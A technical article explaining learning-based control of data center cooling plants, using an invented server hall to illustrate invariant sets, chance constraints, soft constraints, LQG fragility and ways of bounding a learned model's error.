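# Learning-based control with worst-case safety guarantees in physical infrastructure

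## How a cooling plant is controlled, and what learning adds

A learning-based controller makes predictions or decisions using measured data as well as equations and rules that engineers wrote in advance. Operators of data centers, buildings and process plants use learning-based control mostly to save energy. These facilities also have limits on temperature, pressure or flow that must hold whatever the weather and load. Control theory has methods to prove, under stated assumptions, that a limit will hold for every disturbance in a given set. Learning-based control with worst-case guarantees is meant to save energy while still allowing such a proof.

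*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at 30 to 40 percent of a typical data center's energy use, though the share varies a great deal between sites. The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers*, a guide from the US Federal Energy Management Program, gives 2.0 as the PUE of a data center of average efficiency. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge runs at about 1.05, according to *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026). A better controller could therefore save much more energy in an average data center than in a very efficient one.

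### From the server to the cooling tower

Almost all the electricity that servers draw turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, the racks stand in rows between cold and hot aisles. Air from the cold aisle passes through the servers and comes out warm in the hot aisle. An air handler, essentially a large fan with a water-filled coil, takes in the warm air, cools it and blows it back to the cold aisle. The chilled water in the coil absorbs the heat and carries it to the chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water. This loop runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the atmosphere. When the outdoor air is cold and dry enough, some plants stop the chiller's compressor and cool the water with the tower alone. Some facilities, such as Frontier, bring liquid directly to the computing equipment, but Data Center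 Frontier's *Tech Explainer*, a trade-press source, still describes air cooling as dominant in general-purpose data centers.

Control engineers sort the quantities in such a plant by what a controller can do about them. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) does this for a Google server floor with dozens of air handlers. The *inputs* are the fan speed and water valve opening of each air handler. The *state* describes the floor at a given moment, and includes the cold-aisle temperatures, the pressure difference between hot and cold aisles, and the temperature of the air entering and leaving each handler. The *disturbances*, which affect the floor but which its controller cannot set, are the power the servers draw and the temperature of the chilled water as it arrives. These categories depend on where one draws the boundary of the plant. The controller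 of a whole chiller plant sets the chilled water temperature, so there that temperature is an input, and the weather becomes one of the disturbances.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general form as

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ),

where *x* is the state, *u* the input, *w* the disturbance, *k* the time step and *f* the dynamics, meaning the physical behavior that turns the present state into the next one. A *policy* is any rule *u*ₖ = π(*x*ₖ) that maps what the controller measures to an input. A *constraint* is an inequality *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≤ 0 that must hold at every step.

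The main constraint on a server floor is the temperature of the air entering the servers. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends 18 to 27 °C and allows a wider range, according to Data Center Frontier's *Understanding Data Center Temperature Guidelines*. ASHRAE (2015) defines the allowable range as the one in which manufacturers design the equipment to function, and the recommended range as their guidance for high reliability and low power use. Operators therefore keep to the 27 °C limit by choice, and the hardware has some tolerance above it.

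Limits on inputs, such as fan speed, are much easier to keep than limits on states, such as temperature. A controller can avoid exceeding the maximum fan speed by never sending a higher value, but to keep the temperature under its limit, it has to predict what the plant will do over the next few minutes. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran the chiller plants of two commercial facilities under 59 constraints on inputs and 24 on measured quantities. They guaranteed that the input constraints would be met. They found this impossible for the measured quantities, so they used a controller that respects those limits if its predictions are correct.

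### Setpoints, loops and rules

A plant already has a controller before learning is added. Its lowest level consists of local feedback loops, each of which holds one measurement near a target, the *setpoint*. The loops usually use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which bases the correction on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) describes a baseline in which the loop compares the temperature of the air returning from the hall with its setpoint and adjusts the temperature of the supply air accordingly.

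A list of rules above the loops, which engineers call the *sequence of operations*, determines when each chiller, pump and tower turns on or off and which setpoint each loop receives. Some rules are fixed values, and others adjust a value during operation. For example, "trim and respond" logic warms the supply air slightly at each step while few zones of the building are off target, and cools it again once enough of them are. Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues (2026) studied this logic in the field in *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)*.

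This arrangement wastes energy in several ways. Because the loops work independently, some air handlers can settle at full power while others do little, as Lazic and colleagues describe. The cold-aisle temperature is what matters, but it responds slowly and depends on several handlers at once, so each loop on their floor instead regulated the temperature of the air leaving its own handler. The rule list is also inefficient, because there are far too many combinations of setpoints for anyone to tune by hand, and the best one changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment.

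Caution also wastes energy. Most data centers still use hand-tuned control loops that run conservatively to prevent overheating, according to Zhan and colleagues, and the Federal Energy Management Program finds that operators often keep halls well below the recommended temperatures. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10 percent slower cuts its power use by about 27 percent.

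How much of this waste calls for learning is less clear than the literature on learned controllers tends to suggest. Deshpande and colleagues collected results from 17 buildings, mostly offices, where engineers had only reprogrammed the rules for the air handlers. Energy use for heating, ventilation and cooling fell by 2 to 49 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The projects reported their own savings, which the study did not independently check. But even if the true savings were much smaller, a learned controller's 15 percent saving over a neglected rule list would be weak evidence for the value of learning itself.

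Jadhav and Liu estimate that Frontier's cooling plant used about 85 MWh of excess energy in 2023. They fitted a model to the plant's own records and counted any energy use above the model's prediction as excess. The model is off by 0.026 MW on average. If its errors fall evenly above and below the true values, they alone would produce around 110 MWh of apparent excess in a year, so the 85 MWh may not be waste at all. Because the model is fitted to the plant's usual behavior, it also can't reveal waste that occurs every day. More usefully, they note that operators hesitate to adjust setpoints by hand because nobody knows exactly where the safe region ends and the benefit of a small change can disappear in day-to-day noise.

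Overcooling a hall also gives operators more time to respond when a chiller fails. A hall at 21 °C can warm by six degrees before it reaches 27 °C, compared with one degree for a hall at 26 °C. The Federal Energy Management Program sees no operational benefit in overcooling, which is right on a normal day but leaves out this extra time during a failure.

### Planning ahead, and where learning enters

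Model predictive control (MPC) replaces a feedback loop's fixed reaction with a plan. At every step, the controller starts from the measured state, uses a model to predict how the plant would respond to possible input sequences, and searches for the one that minimizes its objective while satisfying the constraints. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures again and repeats the computation. Lazic and colleagues' controller does this every 30 seconds. Because each plan starts from fresh measurements, prediction errors have less chance to accumulate.

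MPC can coordinate all the air handlers at once and include limits on inputs directly in its search. In *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, MPC used about 28 percent less cooling energy than PID under the same workload and held the return-air temperature closer to its setpoint, though the researchers had built the PID loop themselves. MPC plans rely on a forecast of the disturbances, so a plan that meets a temperature limit under the forecast may break it if the disturbances turn out differently. Lazic and colleagues assumed that server power and water temperature would stay at their latest values throughout the plan, which is reasonable most of the time.

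Building the model from physics takes a lot of work for each site. An alternative is a *learned model*, which an algorithm fits to data. It can be quite simple. Lazic and colleagues predicted each temperature and pressure as a weighted sum of nearby sensor readings and inputs over the last five steps, plus the latest disturbances, and learned the weights. Here an optimizer still makes the decision, using the learned model's predictions.

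In *reinforcement learning* (RL), learning shapes the decision itself. The algorithm tries inputs on the plant or on a simulator, or studies records of past inputs, and receives a number for each step, the reward. It then adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ ],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For Luo and colleagues the reward was minus the energy that the chiller plant used in each five-minute step. The border with MPC is not sharp. Their system predicts energy use and constrained measurements with neural networks and then searches through 100,000 candidate inputs, which in operation looks a good deal like optimization over a learned model.

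Luo and colleagues prefer RL partly because, they write, MPC needs a detailed physics-based model for each building. But MPC can also use a learned model, as the controller on the Google server floor did, starting with almost no prior information about the system. The more important difference for safety is what one can prove. The overview by Schoellig and colleagues lists robust constraint satisfaction among the guarantees available for a learned linear model with bounds on its error. It lists no intrinsic guarantee for model-free RL, which learns a policy without any model of the dynamics. An engineer can estimate how wrong a separate model may be and leave room for that error in the plan, but a policy alone provides no such quantity.

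### Why a well-run plant teaches so little

Even years of operating records offer little variety to learn from, because the existing controller does the same thing in the same circumstances. The records therefore contain almost no examples of what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Lazic and colleagues compared a model trained on a week of records from the PID loops with one trained on three hours of data in which fan and valve settings varied randomly within a safe range. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. The model trained on the week of records held temperatures and pressures less tightly, despite having 56 times as much data, and its fan power and water cost about 7 percent more under comparable conditions. This is probably because the PID loops had kept the air leaving each handler at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, a pattern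 that a model can fit very well without capturing the effects of the fans and valves. Luo and colleagues saw the same problem at their sites, where models trained on the rule list's records often made predictions that didn't depend on the control inputs but still had low error.

A model can therefore score well on past records and still be useless for choosing inputs. Random exploration helps, but only within the range that operators consider safe. A simulator can go beyond that range, but it may be inaccurate there. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, warn that existing chiller plant models can be badly wrong outside normal operation, where a learning controller may well take the plant. Their model keeps every simulated heat exchanger within its capacity, whatever the inputs. States near the temperature limit are rare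 in all of these data because the existing controller was meant to keep the plant away from them.

### Ordinary days and the worst one

Operators judge an optimizer by its average performance. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their controller and the rule list for three months at each site. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and load, and weighted each comparison by the time the plant had spent in those conditions. This is a fair way to measure energy use, but it gives an hour of extreme heat no more weight than a mild one. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, yet savings were still smaller when temperature and load were high. The researchers suggest that the controller has fewer choices when equipment is near its maximum capacity. The RL objective is also an average, an expected sum of rewards, so a rare overheating event barely changes it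 unless the penalty is very large.

Many controllers have not been tested on real equipment, even under ordinary conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 control studies and found that 18 had been tested only in simulation and 5 had reached physical hardware or a production facility. These counts are rough because one person classified each study from its abstract.

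A claim of protection must hold for every case in a stated set, including combinations that no trial has tested, such as full servers on the hottest afternoon of the decade. No number of good hours can prove it, because a single bad hour would still refute it. An optimizer often saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits, which uses up the margin that the old rules left. The question is whether a learned controller can achieve those savings and still keep the temperature under its limit in the worst case, and what one would have to know about the plant to prove it.

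### The example hall

The *example hall* is an invented server hall, with invented numbers simple enough to calculate by hand. Its air temperature *T* must not exceed 27 °C. The controller sets a single cooling command *u* between 0 and 1, which removes *u* °C per minute. The heat load adds *w* °C per minute, where *w* is 0.8 in the worst case, so *T* changes at a rate of *w* − *u* °C per minute. Because *u* can change by at most 0.1 per minute, the state of the hall consists of two numbers, the temperature and the current command.

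The 27 °C matches the top of ASHRAE's recommended range. Limits on how fast a command may change are common, and Lazic and colleagues imposed them because large jumps may wear out fans and valves. The remaining values do not describe a real hall, which would have dozens of temperatures, a varying chilled-water supply and sensors that drift.

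## What a worst-case guarantee says

Suppose the example hall is at 26.8 °C, within its 27 °C limit. Its last cooling command was 0.5, and the heat load is at its worst, 0.8 °C per minute. The command can rise by only 0.1 per minute, so the fastest possible response is 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8. Over those three minutes the air warms by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3 °C and reaches 27.1 °C, which no controller can prevent. With a last command of 0.5, the highest safe temperature is therefore 26.7 °C.

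The same sum gives a different ceiling for each command:

| Last command | Warming before cooling matches the worst load | Highest safe temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 0.6 | 0.1 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.3 °C | 26.7 °C |
| 0.3 | 1.0 °C | 26.0 °C |
| 0 | 2.8 °C | 24.2 °C |

On a quiet night with a load of 0.3 and a command of 0.3, the temperature stays constant. It must nevertheless be 26.0 °C or lower, because the load could jump to 0.8 in the next minute. An optimizer that saves energy by turning the cooling down also lowers the maximum safe temperature for the hall.

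### Invariant sets

Control theorists describe such regions as *invariant sets*. A set of states is invariant under a given policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. It is *control invariant* if every state in it has at least one permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. With disturbances, the input has to work for all of them. A set *K* that lies within the constraints is *robust control invariant* if

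for every *x* in *K* there is a permitted input *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *K* for every *w* in *W*,

where *W* is the disturbance set. The order matters, because the controller has to choose *u* before the disturbance arrives. This test looks only one step ahead, but Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, treat it as equivalent to the existence of a controller that keeps the state in *K* forever. The states at or below the ceilings in the table pass it. From 26.7 °C and a last command of 0.5, for instance, a command of 0.6 leads to at most 26.9 °C, which is exactly the ceiling for 0.6.

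Checking only the largest load was enough because the hall is *monotone*, meaning that more heat now never makes it cooler later. Saoud and Arcak use this kind of ordering to simplify the computation. Not every constraint in a cooling plant allows this shortcut. For example, a pressure difference with both an upper and a lower limit needs checks in both directions.

The general way to find the largest such set is to work backwards. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, start with all states that satisfy the constraints now, keep only those from which some input leads back into the set whatever the disturbance, and repeat. For a last command of 0.5, the temperature ceiling in the example hall falls from 27 to 26.8 °C in the first round and to 26.7 °C in the second, where it stays. The whole table stops changing after seven rounds.

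Sometimes this procedure leaves no states, and then no policy can satisfy the constraints indefinitely. Trodden and colleagues derive formulas for disturbance sizes at which this is certain to happen. In the example hall, it happens whenever the worst-case load exceeds 1.0 °C per minute, the most the cooling can remove. Learning would not help there, and the operator would need more cooling capacity or a limit on server load.

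The guarantee also depends on the disturbance set being right. If the load is really 0.9, a controller that starts from the "safe" state of 26.7 °C and increases cooling as fast as it can will let the air reach 27.3 °C. If it stops increasing cooling at 0.8, the temperature will keep rising by 0.1 °C every minute. The proof is still correct in both cases, because it covers only loads up to 0.8.

### Four claims that people call "safe"

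The claim that follows from a robust control invariant set is the strongest one in common use:

*g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≤ 0 for every step *k* and every sequence of disturbances in *W*.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank a worst-case guarantee as the highest level of safety. It requires a set of possible conditions but not their probabilities. This makes the controller conservative, because at every step it has to prepare for the worst combination in the set, however unlikely.

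A *chance constraint* accepts a small probability of failure δ at each step:

Pr[ *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ for every step *k*.

Even with δ = 0.01, violations can be frequent. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes 105,120 of them in a year. If each has a 1 percent chance of ending in a violation, the expected number of violations is about 1,050 a year, or almost three a day, whether or not they are independent. In a real hall they would probably cluster, because a hot room stays hot for a while. The chance constraint allows that 1 percent to be either scattered five-minute excursions or a single heat wave that keeps the hall over its limit for three and a half days.

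What an operator usually wants is a guarantee over a whole trajectory:

Pr[ *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≤ 0 for all *k* from 0 to *N* − 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the probability of at least one violation during the *N* steps. The two versions can differ greatly. If violations were independent, a 1 percent risk per step would give a 5.5 percent chance of a day without violations and practically no chance of a year without any. One can guarantee a 99 percent chance of a year without violations, without assuming independence, by dividing the 1 percent equally among all 105,120 steps, which allows each a risk of about one in ten million. Ten years of five-minute records contain only about a million steps, too few to confirm such a low risk by counting violations. The figure has to come from an assumption about how rare extreme disturbances are. Schoellig and colleagues mention methods that compute the probability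 of staying within a safe set, but these also need a distribution for the disturbances.

If every step carries at least some fixed risk of violating the constraint, the chance of never violating it falls toward zero as the horizon *N* grows, so a trajectory guarantee of this kind has to include *N*. With a learned model, δ is sometimes the probability that the model's error bound is wrong, and the constraints hold at all times if the bound is right. In that case the risk does not grow with the number of steps.

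A third kind of claim is common in reinforcement learning. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a decision problem in which the policy maximizes reward while the expected total cost of violations stays within a budget *d*:

E[ Σₖ *c*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ] ≤ *d*.

The cost *c* can reflect the size of a violation, which a chance constraint does not. But the budget limits only an average. Suppose *c* counts degrees above the limit times minutes, and the budget is 60 degree-minutes a year. A policy can use up this budget by running the hall one degree too hot for one hour each year, or by running it 30 degrees too hot for 20 minutes once every ten years, which is far more serious. The cost also has to be zero, not negative, whenever the constraint holds, or cool hours would offset hot ones. Many formulations also discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, a violation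 a day from now counts about a twentieth as much as one now.

Finally, people call a controller safe because nobody has observed a violation. This describes past operation and, unlike the other three meanings, has no formula. The strength of the evidence depends on how long the record is and which conditions it includes.

Within one plant, these claims often apply to different constraints. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on inputs are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft. Luo and colleagues divided the constraints on their chiller plants the same way. A report that a system "satisfies its safety constraints" therefore means little unless the reader knows which constraints are satisfied and in which of these senses.

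### Soft constraints

Hard constraints can also leave the plant without a command. With the hall at 26.8 °C and a last command of 0.5, an MPC whose plan must keep the hall at or below 27 °C under the worst load has no feasible solution, so the optimizer returns no command even though the plant still needs one.

Engineers usually deal with this by softening the constraint. They let the planned trajectory exceed the limit by an amount εₖ ≥ 0, called the slack, and charge for it:

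*g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≤ εₖ, with objective *J* + λ₁‖ε‖₁ + λ₂‖ε‖₂².

*J* is the original objective, such as energy use. The λ₁ term grows in proportion to the slack, and the λ₂ term grows with its square. A plan now always exists. In the hall, a large enough penalty leads to the fastest ramp and a peak of 27.1 °C, the lowest any controller could achieve under that load.

The form of the penalty affects whether the controller keeps the limit when it can. Suppose each degree over the air temperature limit saves energy worth 3 units. A linear penalty of 5 per degree makes every violation a net loss, so the optimizer avoids violations whenever it can. With only a quadratic penalty of 10ε², the best plan minimizes 10ε² − 3ε, which puts the air ε = 0.15 °C over the limit. The controller would then run slightly too hot all the time, even though it could easily keep the limit. Increasing the quadratic penalty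 makes this excess smaller but never removes it.

Schoellig and colleagues call a linear penalty *exact* when it is large enough. For convex problems, the softened version then has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. "Large enough" means larger than the most that a violation could save under any weather, load and electricity price, so someone has to work out a bound on that saving too. Exactness applies only to the plan. If the forecast is wrong, the real temperature can still exceed the limit even though every εₖ was zero.

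With a soft constraint, the operator no longer has a guarantee that the limit will hold. This seems reasonable for the 27 °C limit, because the hardware tolerates somewhat higher temperatures. Combining a soft limit at 27 °C with a hard limit at the higher temperature where equipment begins to fail would let the controller recover from a small excess and still provide a worst-case guarantee that the hard limit will hold.

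### Stability and optimality

A plant can be stable without being safe. An equilibrium is *stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. A hall that overshoots to 28 °C and then settles at 25 °C can satisfy both definitions even though it exceeded its 27 °C limit. A hall can also be safe without ever settling, for example if it swings between 22 and 26 °C forever. With persistent disturbances, the usual notion is *input-to-state stability*, which bounds the distance from equilibrium by a term that fades with time plus a term that grows with the largest disturbance. The temperature then stays within some band, but that band may extend above 27 °C.

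Optimality guarantees even less. The standard counterexample is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic in states and inputs, and the controller receives only noisy measurements. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which weighs the model's prediction against each new measurement, and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. When the controller can measure the whole state, the corresponding optimal controller has guaranteed *stability margins*, meaning that the real plant can differ from the model by a known amount before the loop becomes unstable. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there are no guaranteed margins when the controller has only noisy measurements.

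His example has two states, one input and one measurement. Let *q* be the weight on the states in the cost and σ the intensity of the noise that drives the plant. The optimal controller then depends on two numbers, *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose that the real plant responds to the input *m* times as strongly as the model. Doyle's conditions show that the loop can be stable only if

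1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*) < *m* < 1 + 1/(*df*).

For *q* = σ = 60, both *f* and *d* are 10, and the loop becomes unstable if the plant responds 1 percent more strongly than the model. For *q* = σ = 9,600, both are 100, and a difference of 0.01 percent makes the loop unstable. Large enough values of *q* and σ make the tolerance arbitrarily small, while the controller remains exactly optimal for the model. In a cooling plant, a valve that passes slightly more water than expected would cause this kind of error.

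Learning the controller does not remove the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a policy search on a version of Doyle's example, using 30,000 random starting points and exact gradients instead of estimates from simulations. The best policy performed 8.3 percent worse than the true optimum. Its control loop became unstable if the plant's gain rose by 1.1 percent or fell by 3.7 percent. When they added random perturbations to the plant's input during training, the margins improved but performance got somewhat worse.

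Fragility can also make learning itself expensive. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any method that turns recorded data into a linear controller. Once there is enough data, this bound is

Tr(*H* *F*⁻¹) / (4*N*),

where *N* is the number of recorded trajectories, *H* measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the model's parameters, and *F* measures how much each trajectory reveals about those parameters. In a variant of Doyle's example, one parameter sets both the penalty on control effort and the measurement noise. As it shrinks, *H* grows as its −3/2 power, while *F* for a fixed data-collecting policy approaches a constant. Making the parameter a hundred times smaller therefore takes about a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost.

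Doyle proved that LQG control has no guaranteed margins, so an engineer has to check the margins of each design, and many designs will pass. This doesn't show that learned optimizers are usually fragile. His plant is unstable without control, unlike a typical server hall, although he notes that stable examples exist too. Lee and colleagues point out that robust alternatives to LQG can help, but that some plants are fragile under any controller, so the plant or its sensors must be changed. Doyle's result also concerns only stability, since the LQG problem has no temperature limit. For a learned optimizer too, a good score on the model or the simulator is no evidence of tolerance to errors in either. That tolerance has to be part of the problem the optimizer solves, and for a worst-case guarantee someone has to state how large the errors can be.

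## Bounding the error of a learned model

A guarantee for a learned controller holds only if its disturbance set covers the errors of the learned model as well as the weather and the load. Write the plant as

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f̂*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) + *e*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) + *w*ₖ,

where *f̂* is the learned model, *e* its error and *w* the outside disturbance. For a linear model, Schoellig and colleagues treat the last two terms as one disturbance,

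*w̃*ₖ = Δ_A *x*ₖ + Δ_B *u*ₖ + *w*ₖ,

where Δ_A and Δ_B are the differences between the true matrices and the learned ones. The disturbance set then has to contain every value that *w̃* can take for permitted states and inputs.

Suppose the cooling in the example hall could be up to 10 percent weaker than its model predicts. At full command the shortfall can reach 0.1 °C per minute, which has the same effect as extra heat, so the worst-case load rises from 0.8 to 0.9 °C per minute. For a last command of 0.5, the highest safe temperature falls from 26.7 to 26.4 °C. This limit is slightly too cautious, because the shortfall is smaller at lower commands. Accounting for this raises it to 26.5 °C.

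Data alone cannot establish the 10 percent figure, because a plant could match its model in every recorded state and still differ from it in an unrecorded one. Every method for bounding the error therefore adds an assumption about how unrecorded states relate to recorded ones.

### Set membership

*Set-membership estimation* assumes a limit *w̄* on the noise and keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data within that limit. For a linear model with parameters θ, and with *z* standing for the state and input together, the remaining set is

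Θ = { θ : ‖*x*ₖ₊₁ − θ*z*ₖ‖ ≤ *w̄* for every recorded step *k* }.

In the example hall, let *b* be the cooling that one unit of command delivers. Its true value is 1, but the controller has no access to it. An engineer can measure the cooling to within 0.05 °C per minute. At a command of 0.4 the measurement is 0.43, so the true cooling is between 0.38 and 0.48, and *b* is between 0.95 and 1.20. At a command of 0.5 the measurement is 0.50, which puts *b* between 0.90 and 1.10. Only values from 0.95 to 1.10 fit both measurements. The cooling is therefore at most 5 percent weaker than nominal, which raises the highest safe temperature for a last command of 0.5 to about 26.6 °C.

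The method needs no probabilities, and if its assumptions hold, the true parameter is certain to be in the set. But data can only refute the noise limit, not confirm it. A third measurement of 0.62 at a command of 0.5 would require *b* to be at least 1.14, which contradicts the first two measurements, so the engineer would know that an assumption was wrong. A measurement of 0.59 would be more dangerous. It would leave *b* between 1.08 and 1.10, a narrow range that excludes the true value because the noise in that measurement was 0.09, above the assumed limit of 0.05. An engineer who sets the noise limit too low can therefore get a set that looks more precise than the correct one.

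### Confidence ellipsoids and safe exploration

If the noise is random, least squares gives an estimate of the parameters and statistics gives a region around it. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, use the standard result for a linear plant with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For each row of the parameter matrix, the estimation error Δ satisfies

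Δᵀ (*n**Q*/σ²) Δ < *c*

with probability at least 1 − α. Here *n* is the number of recorded steps, *Q* is the average of *zz*ᵀ over the data, and *c* is the 1 − α quantile of a chi-squared distribution. This region is an ellipsoid. A simpler and looser version limits the size of the error in the whole matrix, which has *d* rows:

‖Δ‖ < σ √( *d* *c*′ / (*n* λ_min(*Q*)) ),

where *c*′ is the quantile for 1 − α/*d* and λ_min(*Q*) is the smallest eigenvalue of *Q*.

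That eigenvalue is small when some combination of states and inputs hardly varies in the data. This happens when a feedback loop always moves the valve in step with the temperature, which helps explain why the model of Lazic and colleagues learned more from three hours of random settings than from a week of ordinary records. Halving the bound takes four times as much data of the same kind, but more varied data can shrink it much faster.

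An engineer can compute λ_min(*Q*) from the records. Tests on the records can reveal a clear departure from linearity or from independent noise, but they can't show that either assumption holds in conditions the plant has never been in. The formula is also exact only in the limit of many data points.

Collecting varied data requires trying unfamiliar inputs, some of which may overheat the hall. Lu and colleagues at Google start from one input that engineers know to be safe, such as high fan speed and water flow, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. They draw a ball around it that contains every input within a distance δ. The ball counts as safe if no sequence of inputs from it can take a constrained variable over its limit during the next *T* steps under any model within the error bound. The algorithm doubles δ until this test fails and then searches for the largest value that passes.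 The controller can explore freely inside the ball, which grows as new data tighten the error bound.

They tested the method on a stylized model of one fan coil in a Google data center, with five state variables, two inputs and steps of 30 seconds. Each trajectory lasted 20 steps, or ten minutes. In the first experiment the estimated model was exactly right, but the algorithm had to allow for a possible error. Once that allowance exceeded 2.15 percent of the size of the parameter matrix, only the known safe input remained. In the second experiment the algorithm learned the model while exploring. After 20,000 steps, which would take about a week on one real fan coil, the results were:

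| Exploration | Bound on model error | Actual model error |
|---|---|---|
| One growing ball | 0.0305 | 0.0075 |
| Up to 14 growing balls | 0.0224 | 0.0045 |

The bound was four to five times the actual error, even in a simulation that satisfied all the assumptions. Two simplifications also make the tested balls larger than a worst-case guarantee would allow. The algorithm looks for the most dangerous model by local search from a random start, so it can miss it. The experiments required only the *expected* value of the variable to stay within its limit, so noise could still push the variable over.

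### Gaussian processes and the norm bound

A *Gaussian process* can fit nonlinear behavior without a fixed formula for it. It predicts the value of an unknown function *f* at a new point *z* from the recorded points most similar to *z*. A *kernel* κ, which the engineer chooses, defines similarity. The result is a mean μ(*z*) and a standard deviation σ(*z*), with

σ²(*z*) = κ(*z*, *z*) − *K*_zᵀ (*K* + Σ_w)⁻¹ *K*_z.

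*K* contains the similarities among the recorded points, *K*_z their similarities to *z*, and Σ_w the noise variance. The error bound has the form

|*f*(*z*) − μ(*z*)| ≤ β σ(*z*) for all *z*, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The factor β is the sum of a noise term and a number *B*, which must be at least the *norm* of *f* in the kernel's space of functions (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space). Roughly, the norm measures how much a function bends compared with what one would expect from the kernel. A function with many small wiggles can have a much larger norm than a smooth one with the same range and steepest slope.

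In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined how people use this bound in SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller while it runs the plant. SafeOpt tries only settings for which the lower bound μ − βσ meets the safety requirement. As far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced β with a constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function sometimes left the resulting band by a wide margin, even in fairly easy cases. A version with a valid β remained safe and performed well. But a valid β requires a valid *B*, and they know of no way to derive *B* from what engineers usually know about a plant. When they set *B* too small, significant safety violations followed.

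Their alternative, LoSBO, replaces the norm with a *Lipschitz constant* *L*, a limit on how steeply *f* can change. If the noise is at most *E*, a measurement *y*ᵢ at a point *z*ᵢ implies

*f*(*z*) ≥ *y*ᵢ − *E* − *L*‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖.

This is a form of set membership for nonlinear functions. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor choice of β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this critique, LoSBO also outperformed the existing methods on several classes of test function.

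Other papers keep the norm and try to estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data and notes that too high a value makes the algorithm overcautious, while too low a value can make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves the resulting algorithm safe with high probability. It also argues that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

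That objection is right if the engineer has nothing but data. A function can have a narrow spike between two measurements, which would raise both its norm and its steepest slope. In a cooling plant, however, the slope is the extra cooling gained by opening the valve slightly wider, and it is limited by the valve's flow curve and the size of the coil. Those limits don't give an engineer a similar way to put a number on *B*, so the critique of the norm bound seems to hold for plants of this kind.

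### Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

One can compute a Lipschitz constant for a neural network from its weights. A network applies a series of weight matrices *W*ⁱ with simple nonlinear functions between them. If those functions never amplify a difference between two inputs, as is the case for common choices, then

‖*f̂*(*z*) − *f̂*(*z*′)‖ ≤ *L*_f̂ ‖*z* − *z*′‖, with *L*_f̂ = ∏ᵢ ‖*W*ⁱ‖₂.

This bound can be very loose. Four matrices of norm 2 give a limit of 16, even if the network never gets nearly that steep. Schoellig and colleagues describe how designers can rescale the matrices during training to keep the product of their norms small.

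The calculation limits how fast the network's *predictions* change, and a smooth network can still be wrong. A bound on its error also needs a Lipschitz constant *L*_f for the plant:

‖*f*(*z*) − *f̂*(*z*)‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*z*ᵢ) − *f̂*(*z*ᵢ)‖ + (*L*_f + *L*_f̂) ‖*z* − *z*ᵢ‖.

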